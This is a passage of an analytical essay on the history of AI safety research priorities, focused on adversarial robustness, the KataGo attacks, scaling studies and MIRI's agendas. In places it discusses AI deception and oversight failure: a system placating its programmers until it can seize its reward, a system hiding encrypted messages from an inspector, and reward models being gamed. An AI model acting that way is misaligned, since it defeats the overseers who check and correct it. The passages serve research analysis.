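The clearest statement from MIRI came in 2018, when Yudkowsky commented on a summary of Christiano's research. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a later essay on adversarial examples, quotes the exchange. Yudkowsky expected any network trained in the usual way on human-labelled data to contain "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary by the standards of the training data but get an answer nobody intended. Yudkowsky thought a powerful intelligence would be able to find them. Yudkowsky didn't expect more computing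 power to remove them, or Goodfellow to have removed them by the time someone was building human-level AI, but recommended giving Goodfellow a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it productively.

Christiano, who was more hopeful, guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. He thought that with enough of both, adversarial training, or training a network on attacks against itself, would probably work. He was predicting that researchers could solve the problem if they tried, so his optimism doesn't imply that they can ignore it.

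By 2018, two of the community's most influential thinkers had rejected the idea that adversarial examples would disappear by themselves as networks grew. Neither statement contradicts the 2014 agenda. Yudkowsky was describing how well a network learns a boundary people have drawn, and an agent could perceive its surroundings perfectly and still have learned that boundary wrongly.

### Superhuman and still easy to beat

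*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) contains the plainest claim that the community held this belief. The essay, published by FAR AI, a safety research organisation founded in 2022, states that the safety community had "often assumed" that robustness would arrive naturally as systems became more capable and general. FAR AI didn't identify there who had assumed this or when.

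FAR AI's best evidence that the assumption was wrong came from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It played far better than any human, and it had learned by playing against itself, so it had faced opponents trying to beat it from the start of its training.

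Their attacker was another network, which played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for a response to any position but could not see the weights. The first version that worked got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule to prevent this and trained the attacker again.

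The new attacker lured KataGo into surrounding a small group of stones with a large ring, then captured the whole ring. KataGo apparently could not reliably tell when a ring-shaped group was in danger. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and its training used less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, it lost 72% of the time. The attacker was otherwise a poor player that amateurs could beat. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

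KataGo's developer then added examples of the ring attack to its training, and the new version stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained that attacker further, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which they trained the attacker and defender in turn. A new attacker beat the final defender in 81% of games, with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. A program with a different kind of network also lost to the ring attack, which human novices can easily learn to avoid.

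These results are evidence against the belief that robustness comes with skill. KataGo was superhuman by a wide margin, at a game in which every opponent is an adversary, yet it still had a flaw that a weak player could exploit. The researchers rightly called this a favourable case for robustness, so the failure is more informative than another misclassified photograph.

KataGo's defeats are much weaker evidence about self-repair. KataGo can't read about its own defeats, study its own weights or decide to train differently, but a superintelligence might do all three. FAR AI acknowledged in its essay that an aligned system with adversarial weaknesses might not be dangerous, especially if it could improve itself and fix them.

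FAR AI's main concern in the essay was what it calls helpers, the smaller networks that people use to train or check a more powerful system, such as reward models and tools that inspect another network for signs of deception. A helper has to work while the powerful system is still learning, before anything exists that could repair the helper. FAR AI also pointed out that finding an exploit can be much easier than building the system it targets. A new attacker decisively beat the undefended KataGo after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time. Reward models for language had shown a milder form of the problem by giving high scores to gibberish, so developers had to penalise the main model for straying too far from its original way of writing.

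A reasonable reply, which the essay partly concedes, is that developers can keep collecting human judgements while the system trains, as Christiano and colleagues did, so that the reward model learns from each exploit. The reward model would then only have to be right about what the system is currently doing. But people have to notice and correct each exploit faster than the system finds new ones, and they can't do this if the exploit fools them too.

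FAR AI roughly estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It gave a 45% chance that the problem would be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. These are guesses, but they show how the old argument can be partly right. By these estimates, a solution is more likely to come later, from machines or richer societies, but that would be too late for the helpers.

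### Does robustness grow with scale?

Gleave (2024), a co-founder of FAR AI, asked in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* whether the first models able to cause serious harm will still be vulnerable to simple tricks. Several groups have since measured how robustness changes as models grow, and their results depend on the kind of error they look for.

Larger models clearly cope better with ordinary disturbances. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the average success rate of six kinds of attack on image models fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. Some of these attacks, such as random noise and a standard collection of artistic renderings, involve no search for a particular model's errors. Language models show a similar pattern. *FLUKE* (2025) tested Llama models on school mathematics problems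 after small changes to the wording. Spelling changes affected 10% of problems for the smallest model, 2% for one about nine times as large, and 2% for a third nearly six times the size of the second. Negation affected 22%, 17% and 18%. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compared 21 language models and found that those with more capacity generally withstood more tampering with the examples in their prompts, provided they could learn from such examples.

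Size protects a model less reliably when somebody searches for its errors. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, 2024) trained models of very different sizes on simple classification tasks, then ran an automatic search for short strings of text that would change their answers. On film reviews, the attack succeeded against the smallest model almost every time, and against the largest, with about 12 billion weights, less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion weights did worse than one a fiftieth of its size. On a third task, comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

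Adversarial training changed this. Five rounds of it cut the attack's success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%, and larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness. At every size tested, though, doubling both sides' computing power still favored the attacker. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think that very large models might eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports a similar result for models that search for documents. Their robustness to attack followed no clear trend with size before adversarial training, but rose smoothly with size afterward.

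Reward models matter most for Goodfellow's argument, and the evidence on them is discouraging. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examines three strong reward models of the same family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. Their makers had trained them on 26 million pairs of answers, each marked to show which was better, but not, as far as the researchers knew, on attacks. The 3-billion-weight model was generally the hardest to fool. One attack, which inserts a sentence into the text, worked better the larger the model was. Three models are a small sample, but the results don't support the idea that a better judge of human preferences is automatically harder to deceive.

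The best-defended chatbots have become much better at resisting attacks. *SoK* (2026) compares older language models, against which the strongest attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, with several newer ones, against which they almost never did, and suggests that dedicated safety training and testing explain much of the difference. But a newer release isn't always more robust than the one before it. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that the newest of three Anthropic models was the least robust.

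Christiano's 2018 guess has held up fairly well in these experiments, since larger networks do make adversarial training more effective. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* adds an experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, who trained image classifiers to resist attack and then looked for image changes that still fooled them. Those changes also altered how people labelled the pictures, at least when people saw them for less than a second. This suggests that the trained networks had learned to classify images somewhat as people do. A reader of the essay objected that adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and a supply of correct answers, and that neither exists when the "attacker" is a superintelligence searching for ways to satisfy its goal. The Go results support this objection, because each defence worked mainly against attacks it had already faced.

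### Whose choices did the belief guide?

The experiments are evidence about whether the belief was true, not whether anyone acted on it, and nobody could have read them in 2014.

The 2014 agenda is good evidence about MIRI because Soares and Fallenstein stated the criterion as a reason for choosing topics and named computer vision as something that machines could take over. But the agenda also excluded topics that were already crowded or that would be useful for any intelligent system, and computer vision was both. MIRI would probably have left it out even if nobody there had thought that machines would improve their own computer vision. The agenda supports only an inference about adversarial robustness.

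The belief that a superintelligence would correct its own mistakes is a poor explanation of MIRI's choices after 2016. Taylor and colleagues had explained why adversarial examples threaten learned goals, and Yudkowsky thought the problem important enough to deserve a billion dollars, yet MIRI did very little research on it. Yudkowsky's pessimism about fixing ordinary neural networks may have mattered more, since it would have given MIRI little reason to try.

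For the wider community, the main evidence is FAR AI's sentence from 2023, written more than five years after Goodfellow's talk. FAR AI's researchers worked in the community and had probably heard the assumption many times. They also had a reason to stress it, because the research they were proposing would be less urgent if it were true. The sentence makes it likely that the belief was common in conversation, but it doesn't show that anyone turned down a robustness project because of it. A grant rejection or an email from 2015 that gave this reason would be much stronger evidence.

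The belief fits the order in which the community took up different topics, which many explanations can't account for. It predicts early interest in learning from people, because machines can't safely choose their own goals, and in interpretability, because people need to check a machine that might deceive them. It also predicts that interest in errors of perception would come late. It even fits MIRI's work in 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein discussed unfamiliar inputs as a problem in learning values and barely mentioned recognising objects.

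The timing is harder to interpret. Goodfellow publicly answered the argument at the end of 2017, and most of the community's own robustness research came after 2018. This would fit if the argument had discouraged people from doing this work. But the community was also gaining staff and money in those years, and new staff could have produced the same rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

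## Choosing neglected problems and leaving the rest to others

Someone could think adversarial robustness was important, doubt that a machine would ever fix it, and still leave it alone because others were already working on it. Effective altruists had turned this reasoning into two rules. They favored problems for their neglectedness, or how little work the problems already received, and they avoided work with high replaceability, which someone else would probably have done anyway. Both rules steer a small group away from busy fields, and deep learning was becoming very busy.

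### How the rules work

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, makes the case for working on neglected problems in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, devised the framework, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff at FHI. The framework multiplies three quantities to estimate how much good one more person can do on a problem. Scale is how much better solving the problem would make the world. Solvability is the share of the problem that doubling the current effort would solve. Neglectedness is the proportional increase in effort from adding one person, which is larger in a small field than in a large one.

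Proportions matter because people usually take the best opportunities first and leave less valuable ones for those who come later. Mass immunisation of children, for example, is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor can probably do more good elsewhere.

80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of effort achieves about the same amount. Suppose ten researchers can join either a field of 10 people or a field of 1,000. If n people already work in a field, the number of doublings that ten more people add is

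log₂((n + 10) / n)

Ten researchers would double the small field but add only about 0.014 of a doubling to the large one. If a doubling solves the same share of each problem, they would solve about 70 times as large a share of the small field's problem. They should therefore choose the small field even if they think the other problem is 50 times as important. A group that follows this rule can sincerely praise a field without ever working in it.

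Work is replaceable to the extent that someone else would have done it anyway. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the job and saved many of the same patients, so the surgeon's contribution is smaller than 100 lives. Similarly, if a researcher publishes a result that another laboratory would have published a year later, the contribution is a year's head start. 80,000 Hours points out in *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* that work is more likely to be replaceable in crowded areas, so avoiding replaceable work usually leads to the same choices as favouring neglected problems. But by 2015 the organisation gave replaceability less weight than it once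 had, partly because a skilled job often stays empty when a good candidate turns it down.

Counting a new field's current researchers and forecasting future work on it can give different answers about whether it is neglected. In January 2015, adversarial examples would have looked highly neglected based on the number of researchers. A forecast might have led to the opposite conclusion, because companies that wanted to sell driverless cars had an obvious reason to pay for the research. 80,000 Hours recommends asking whether markets, governments or other people will solve a problem, but admits that it has no general way to allow for future effort.

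It also warns that neglect is a good sign only if other people have bad reasons for it. Crowded problems call for the same caution, because the crowd may be working on a slightly different problem from the one that matters. The essay *against neglectedness* also objects that the rule ignores how steeply returns diminish, and that it doesn't apply where progress is worth little until somebody combines all the parts. Safe AI could easily be such a problem, because a system with a well-chosen goal is of limited use if anyone can trick it, and a system that nobody can trick is dangerous if its goal is wrong.

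### "Uncrowded" and "focused"

MIRI's 2014 agenda contains the clearest evidence that people in the AI risk community chose research this way. Soares and Fallenstein limited it to problems that were tractable, uncrowded, focused and unsafe to delegate to machines. By "uncrowded" they meant that not many researchers were already studying a problem and that ordinary AI research might not solve it. Program verification failed this test, although they called its techniques "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs and did not argue that it was irrelevant to superintelligence.

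Verification was an established field, however. Adversarial examples were not a crowded topic in 2014, so the topic met the first half of Soares and Fallenstein's definition. To exclude it, they would have had to predict that ordinary research would solve it, and they made no such prediction in the agenda.

The "focused" criterion gave a separate reason to avoid mainstream work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted tools for designing aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general. They feared somebody would build powerful AI long before anyone had the tools to use it safely, and they noted far more effort was going into making AI capable than into aligning it.

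Suppose powerful AI is 15 years away and the tools for using it safely are 20 years away, leaving a dangerous gap of five years. If a discovery brings both forward by a year, the gap is still five years but starts sooner. If it brings the tools forward by a year and powerful AI by only a month, the gap shrinks to four years and one month. On this view, research can make every existing system safer and still not help with the long-term problem, because it also speeds up AI capabilities.

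Much robustness research looks like the first kind of discovery. A company can't sell a driverless car that fails in fog, so a method that makes the car reliable in fog also brings the product to market. Interpretability has a similar double use, since engineers who can see why a network fails can build a better one.

But Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that the agenda's own topics also had this problem. Some people thought that decision theory and logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted) sounded like general AI research. Soares and Fallenstein agreed that progress on these topics might make intelligent systems easier to design, but defended the work on the grounds that it would make aligned systems "markedly easier" to design. This defence depends on how much the work would help alignment compared with AI capabilities in general, and a robustness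 researcher could have made the same defence. Nobody could use the criterion to exclude a field without estimating both effects, and in 2014 anyone's estimates would have been guesses.

### Advice to donors

The same reasoning guided some donations. At the end of 2016, a donor who had once interned at MIRI published a long review of the year's research on AI risk to help other donors choose between organisations. The reviewer tried to judge how replaceable each paper was by asking whether AI researchers with no concern about safety would probably have written it anyway. MIRI's mathematical work did very well by this standard. A year later, the review was tied for the most upvoted post on effective altruism's main online forum.

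In 2016, MIRI announced that it would spend more time on machine learning. The reviewer thought this might be a mistake, because mainstream researchers could take on machine learning work much more easily than agent foundations, and the work seemed to lie outside MIRI's expertise. The reviewer conceded that machine learning work was more directly relevant and that mainstream researchers had generally not done it.

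The concession weakens the argument considerably, because replaceability depends on what other people would do, and the best available evidence was that they hadn't done it so far. In the 2017 review, the same donor dropped the "possibly" and called the move a mistake, but added that most of MIRI's published work still seemed to be on agent foundations, which hardly anyone else would work on.

The donor's own gifts show how much weight the rule could carry. In 2016 the reviewer was generally more confident that FHI's research would be useful than that MIRI's would. The reviewer also thought it quite likely that somebody would build general AI by a route that made MIRI's plans unworkable, for instance by simply adding enough layers to a neural network. Yet MIRI's work was harder to replace, and the reviewer decided to give to both organisations but somewhat more to MIRI. (The reviews give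 these decisions in a simple cipher, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first.)

The reviewer was not hostile to deep learning, and called *Concrete Problems* arguably the best paper of 2016 and the experiment on learning from human preferences possibly their favourite of 2017. But in the second review, the reviewer gave little credit to work that made present systems safer without addressing the larger problems, believing that such work probably hastened unsafe human-level AI. The reviewer declined to name the papers they had in mind, so it is unclear whether any were about robustness.

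### Scoring the fields in 2020

Critch later put numbers on similar judgements, after spending two years writing and thinking about *ARCHES*. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) gives each of ten fields scores out of ten for how much new contributions would help to prevent an existential catastrophe, how much a researcher could learn from the field, and how neglected it was in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. Critch called the scores entirely subjective. "Neglect" here means how little technical progress a field has made compared with what it needs, so a crowded field can still score highly for neglect.

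| Field | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning human preferences | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Critch thought that robustness to changing conditions had never been especially neglected in the history of automation and probably never would be, because companies need reliable systems before they can sell them. He also gave the field a low score for helpfulness because he expected progress on robustness mainly to help companies put more AI into use sooner, and thought its researchers were blind to the social effects of the technology they were helping to build.

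In a reply to the survey, Paul Christiano questioned the assumption behind this, that reliability alone determines when a company releases a system. If a company releases a system as soon as its reliability reaches 90 out of 100, better robustness research lets the company release it sooner, but the system's reliability is still 90. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. If a company requires reliability and speed to add up to 150, research that raises reliability from 80 to 90 lets it release a system with a speed of 60 instead of 70. Robustness research would then make the systems in use safer. Critch answered that reliability dominates such decisions so strongly that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct.

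Neither Critch nor Christiano had measurements to support his picture. Critch's fits products that are useless until they work reliably, such as surgical robots, while Christiano's fits products that people will use despite known faults, such as chatbots. Christiano also thought the survey missed the purpose of robustness research, which is to find out whether a system will keep behaving well when its makers can test it only during training. Many people expected much of the harm from AI to come from systems that stopped behaving well after training.

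The scores can also help test whether the community followed the rule. If neglect alone had guided its choice of topics, agent foundations and interpretability should have come first in 2015, and they did attract early interest. But the community took up learning from people far more eagerly than robustness to unfamiliar inputs, although the two have the same scores for helpfulness and for neglect in 2015. Critch also gave a commercial reason to expect that learning from people would not stay neglected, since advertisers have always wanted to know what people prefer. These are one person's scores, made five years later, with no separate entry for adversarial robustness, but they suggest that neglect was at most one consideration among several.

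### Counting the people who weren't trying to help

Estimates of neglect depend on whose work counts. Seb Farquhar's estimate of spending on AI safety in 2018 explicitly left out people who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons. Across problem areas, 80,000 Hours usually counted only direct effort, by people who were trying to solve the problem in question, though it knew that indirect effort could be larger. Most progress against ageing, for instance, probably comes from biomedical researchers who are studying something else. 80,000 Hours corrected for this by giving such problems a lower score for solvability, because other people would already have tried many of the promising approaches. Counting only direct effort without this correction would make a field look more neglected than it was.

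Gavin Leech tried to estimate the missing work in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). Leech started with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, between about 84,000 and 103,000, and multiplied it by the share of their work that might help with the long-term problem:

relevant share = C·CS·SL + S·SL

C is the share of AI research that aims at capabilities, and CS is the share of that research that also helps with short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems. S is the share of AI research that aims directly at short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety. The first term covers capabilities research that improves long-term safety by accident, and the second covers research that improves it while aiming at short-term safety.

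As an example with made-up values, suppose C is 0.9, CS is 0.05, S is 0.02, SL is 0.1 and there are 90,000 academics. The first term is 0.0045 and the second is 0.002, so the relevant share is 0.0065, equivalent to 585 people. Leech then assumed that each unit of such work was 80% less effective than work aimed at the long-term problem. This leaves the equivalent of 117 people, close to the roughly 110 AI researchers in one review of the risk community's output for 2019.

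The final answer is proportional to SL, because SL multiplies both terms. In this example, the equivalent of 5,850 academics do something useful for short-term safety, and SL determines how much of that work carries over. If SL is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the answer drops from 117 people to about 12. Nobody had measured SL, and reasonable people could easily differ on it by a factor of ten. Leech was confident that the academic contribution was notable but had little confidence in his estimates, and he warned that intellectual impact doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people.

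Leech also looked for examples and quickly found nine notable academic contributions, including inverse reinforcement learning, TAMER and adversarial training. These support the idea that useful work came from outside the community, but they don't show how common it was.

Commenters on the essay disagreed mostly about the discount. One gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right, but argued that alignment probably needs "really focused attention", so people trying to do something else will seldom help with its core problems. This commenter credited the risk community with about 70% of the field's total value. If that community had 110 people and 585 academics produced the rest, the average academic contributed about 8% as much as the average community member, a discount of 92%. Another commenter was very unsure how much motive matters and thought the loss could be anywhere from 10%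 to 98%.

A further objection was to counting neighbouring fields at all. One commenter noted that thousands of academics study animals and that some of what they learn bears on animal suffering, but thought it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare is not neglected. The same commenter expected academics or companies to do much more safety work later, and explained that arguments about leaving work to people outside effective altruism referred to this future work. Soares and Fallenstein left this forecast out of their agenda.

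A commenter whose team was putting AI systems into hospital radiology clinics said that the clinics' images differed from the ones the systems had learned from. The team was therefore building extra models to detect unusual images and to check that each scan showed the right part of the body, the right way up. The commenter thought every large company trying to use deep learning faced similar difficulties and had a strong commercial incentive to solve them.

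The same commenter thought that explainability, the study of how to explain a model's decisions, had many papers, but that more than 90% of the work had very little value for understanding how models compute their answers. Hardly anyone was studying that harder question. Someone who looked only at the number of papers would have concluded that the field didn't need more people.

### Did the others solve it?

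Leaving a problem to other people makes sense if they will solve it, or if one's own help would make little difference. Many other people did work on adversarial robustness. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini told alignment researchers that over about ten years, researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples and had made "very limited progress" on the basic problem of classifying slightly altered images correctly.

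Carlini demonstrated this on a defence from a leading computer security conference earlier that year. The defended classifier labelled 92% of ordinary images correctly. When Carlini ran the attack that came with the defence, accuracy rose to 100% on the images tested, although an attack is supposed to lower it. The attack was apparently following the gradient in the wrong direction. Carlini reversed the direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

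Carlini then turned to the best defences, since any large field contains some bad papers. Their accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images had risen fairly steadily up to 2020. If that trend had continued, accuracy would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk. Instead, it levelled off soon after 2020, even though image classifiers are so easy to test that Carlini could find out within two days whether a new defence worked.

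In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) put much of the blame on researchers concentrating on improving benchmark scores and neglecting rigorous testing. Later tests showed that most of the new rule-of-thumb defences were flawed, often by using standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out. Some methods could prove a model robust, but most of them couldn't handle large datasets or needed far more computing power.

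Whether the AI risk community chose well depends on which account is right. If the problem was too hard, as Carlini thought it might have been, another ten or twenty researchers would probably have achieved little, and the community was right to work on something else. If researchers failed because they were chasing benchmark scores, a small group that cared about the worst case might have added a lot, and the thousands of papers would be a poor measure of how much useful work was being done. Schwinn and colleagues make a good case that bad incentives explain the flawed defences. They are less convincing about the best defences, which had passed careful tests and still stopped improving.

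Adversarial robustness researchers were also working mostly on a narrower problem than the one that mattered for superintelligence. A researcher who followed Goodfellow's advice and studied the inputs a reward maximiser would visit, instead of tiny changes to pixels, would have joined a much smaller field than the total number of papers suggests. The argument for choosing neglected problems would then have been a reason to work on adversarial robustness.

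Carlini advised the alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require a solution to adversarial examples. This is sensible where possible, but anyone who trains a system to maximise the score of a learned reward model already faces some form of the problem, even if they leave it to specialists. A commenter on Leech's essay argued that people can safely neglect one of two lines of research when the two are alternatives, but alignment and robustness complement each other, so people probably need to solve both.

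Commercial incentives have worked better for chatbots, which have become much more resistant to attack. Someone relying on replaceability would have predicted roughly this. But the improvement came about a decade after the first paper on adversarial examples, and some of the companies responsible employ people with a stated interest in AI risk.

On balance, the choice was defensible in 2014 but became harder to defend. The 2014 definition of "uncrowded" depended both on how many people were studying a problem and on whether normal research would solve it. Within a few years, adversarial robustness was very crowded but still unsolved. A group using both criteria would have had a reason to reconsider the problem, even if crowding alone would have kept it away.

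### Which delays the rule explains

Neglectedness and replaceability can be reasons not to work on a problem, but they aren't reasons to ignore the research on it. If anything, someone who leaves a problem to others has to read more, to know what they are doing and whether it is working. Soares and Fallenstein did this for program verification but not for adversarial examples, and neither consideration explains the omission.

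The rule of choosing neglected problems explains what happened next better. It predicts that a community will notice a busy field, approve of it and do little of the work, which is roughly what happened with adversarial robustness between 2016 and 2018. It also fits the early interest in agent foundations and interpretability. It cannot explain why learning from people moved so quickly from proposal to experiment, since advertisers and roboticists had been interested in that for years. The belief that machines can't safely choose their own goals explains that difference better.

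Organisations also applied the rule unevenly. The Future of Life Institute gave some of its first grants to academics outside effective altruism, though a strict follower of replaceability might have expected their work to happen anyway. Even MIRI, in a later reply beneath Leech's essay, said its staff had done so little on the 2016 machine learning agenda mostly because they hadn't found its problems tractable enough, rather than citing crowding.

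This explanation has the most trouble with timing. Adversarial robustness grew more crowded every year, yet the community did most of its own robustness research after 2018, when crowding should still have kept it away. Perhaps its members had been counting on others to solve the problem, then stopped. Schwinn and colleagues recount that by 2018, researchers had shown that a few careful testing principles were enough to break most published defences. Anyone who had left the problem to the mainstream then had good evidence that the mainstream was not solving it. This would explain the timing, but none of the agendas, reviews or replies from the period gives it as a reason for starting work on robustness.

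## The preference for theory over experiments

MIRI's staff worked on the problems in their 2016 agenda mostly with mathematics, although experiments may help solve problems that mathematicians can't. Nearly all mainstream work on the failures of deep networks was experimental. People who trusted proofs far more than experiments could agree that this work mattered and still see no way to build on it.

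### Why MIRI distrusted testing

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), the original version of MIRI's first agenda, argued that tests could not justify trusting a superintelligent system, "even if the testing is extensive". People build tests from situations they can imagine, but such a system might find plans that nobody had imagined, much as the evolutionary program found its makeshift radio. A clever system might also behave well only while it is weak. If its programmers punish it for trying to seize control of its reward, it may learn to placate them until it no longer has to.

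Testing has limits even when the system isn't deceiving its testers. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the system could still fail as often as about 300 times in every million decisions. This bound also assumes that the system will meet the same kinds of situations in use as in the tests.

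Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted what they called a formal understanding. People would need to know precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why that system should solve it. Researchers could not know the second until somebody built the system, but they could start on the first at once.

They illustrated this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess position dictates the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon answered by imagining a tree of all possible games. The first branches are White's possible moves, each of which branches into Black's possible replies, and so on until every game ends. The machine marks each ending as a win, a loss or a draw, then works backwards to find the best first move, assuming that each player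 always takes the branch that is best for them.

No computer can build the whole tree. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking six moves ahead (three for each player) means considering about 730 million sequences. Practical programs stop early and use a rough rule, such as counting the pieces left, to guess who is winning. But a programmer who knows about the tree knows that the rule should estimate the result of a complete search. Soares and Fallenstein thought that general intelligence had no equivalent of the tree yet, so somebody might build a powerful system out of rough rules that happened to work and have only intuition for deciding whether to trust it.

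The analogy explains well why theory helps, but it leaves out a lot, as the later Go results show. KataGo searches a tree of moves, so its makers understood exactly what problem it was solving. But its rough rule is a trained network, and nothing in the theory of trees suggested that this network would misjudge ring-shaped groups of stones. KataGo doesn't refute Soares and Fallenstein, who had said that both kinds of knowledge were essential, but its failure was in the part they had postponed.

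They also had a practical reason for starting with theory. Nobody had a design for a smarter-than-human system, so they had nothing suitable to experiment on, but a better understanding of the problem would be useful whether such systems arrived in ten years or a hundred. They wrote in the original agenda that when mistakes can cost lives, it is crucial "that the theory come first". In the revised version, Soares and Fallenstein asked only that "certain theoretical insights" come first.

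### The case for working on real systems

As soon as MIRI released the agenda, one reader objected in the online discussion of it, *MIRI's technical research agenda*. The reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the machines existed, and thought safety and capability would have to develop together. In the reader's experience, even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

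Adversarial examples are a good example of what a prototype can reveal. Researchers found them by experimenting on networks with excellent test scores, not by deducing them from a theory of learning, and the first popular explanation for them has not fully held up. The discovery supports MIRI's premise that good test results aren't enough, but it counts against MIRI's conclusion that the theory should come first.

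Both sides have appealed to the history of science. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, defends MIRI's ambition in *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment. He argues that some scientific theories hold far beyond the cases people had examined, and that aligning a superintelligence requires knowledge of that kind. A commenter replied that steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics and gave scientists something to measure. Another answered that James Watt's engine depended on Joseph Black's discovery of latent heat, but conceded that Black was more of an experimenter than a theorist.

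The steam engine is weak evidence on whether AI safety research needs theory before experiments, because engineers could learn from a boiler that exploded. MIRI was worried about an AI failure that would leave nobody able to learn from it.

### Eight problems from machine learning

In May 2016, MIRI announced that half of its team (Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) would spend most of their time for at least a year on eight problems suggested by machine learning. Progress in deep learning had led them to ask what would happen if similar methods produced general AI. They described the work as theoretical, but expected it to be easier to share with machine learning researchers than MIRI's recent work on logic and game theory. The eight problems became the AAMLS agenda.

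One of them was inductive ambiguity detection, which MIRI had illustrated in 2014 with the machine that built cheerful dolls. The new example used training photographs in which every tank appears on a cloudy day and every scene without a tank is sunny. A classifier could fit these photographs by detecting either tanks or clouds. The two rules give different answers for a tank in sunshine, so a safe system should ask its operators about that picture.

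Two rules are easy to compare, but an enormous number of rules fit a deep network's training examples, and some of them will disagree about almost any new picture. A system that queried a person about every disagreement would never stop, while one that skipped most of them might miss one that mattered. MIRI wanted a way to limit both the errors and the queries before anyone used the system. Taylor and colleagues added that the system's own behaviour could change the inputs it receives. An enemy who learns about a tank detector may start disguising tanks, and most existing guarantees would then no longer apply.

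Another problem, informed oversight, concerned work that is hard for a person to check. A system trained to write original stories by having people score its output might instead reword a published novel. A scorer far more intelligent than the system could still miss this, because rewording a novel is easier than detecting that it has been reworded. Taylor and colleagues gave a more extreme example, in which a system that draws cats hides an encrypted message in tiny variations of colour that look like random noise. Without the key, even a much more intelligent inspector has no effective way to tell that picture from one with no message.

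Christiano had suggested training such a system to produce a report with each piece of work. For a story, the report might list the books it borrowed from, and the training would reward an informative report even when the information lowered the story's score. Taylor and colleagues liked the idea but could not say what reports should contain in general. A list of books would not expose a hidden message, and nobody could design a report to expose a kind of cheating they had not thought of. Interpretability research might have helped, since an overseer who can see a system's reasons doesn't have to judge it by its output alone. Taylor and colleagues reviewed that research too, but thought people did not yet know what sort of guarantee it should provide.

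MIRI's July post releasing AAMLS, *New paper*, compares the three technical agendas of the time. Agent foundations started with the long-term problems that people understood least, because those seemed likely to need the most work and to change the overall picture most. *Concrete Problems* started with the long-term problems most applicable to existing systems, because those were the easiest to connect to other people's research. AAMLS was in between, applying MIRI's standard of proof to problems from machine learning.

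### Why little came of it

*Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, Taylor's personal account from 2017, said that the work had gone wrong mainly because the problems were very hard. Taylor had picked them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable. The belief that they were solvable often rested on the vague observation that people manage something similar, which gave the researchers little to start from. Taylor's own work on ambiguity detection looked in retrospect like a dead end. Agent foundations had gone better. Researchers in that area had felt strongly that logical uncertainty must have some solution, and in 2016 they produced logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims.

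The AAMLS problems were also hard to approach through theory alone. People at MIRI could recognise a good answer to a question about logical uncertainty, but for some of the new problems, such as getting a system to care about the world instead of its own sensors, Taylor was not sure the question had a recognisable mathematical form. Taylor strongly preferred theory to experiments, but called this a personal bias and did not know how far to recommend it to the field.

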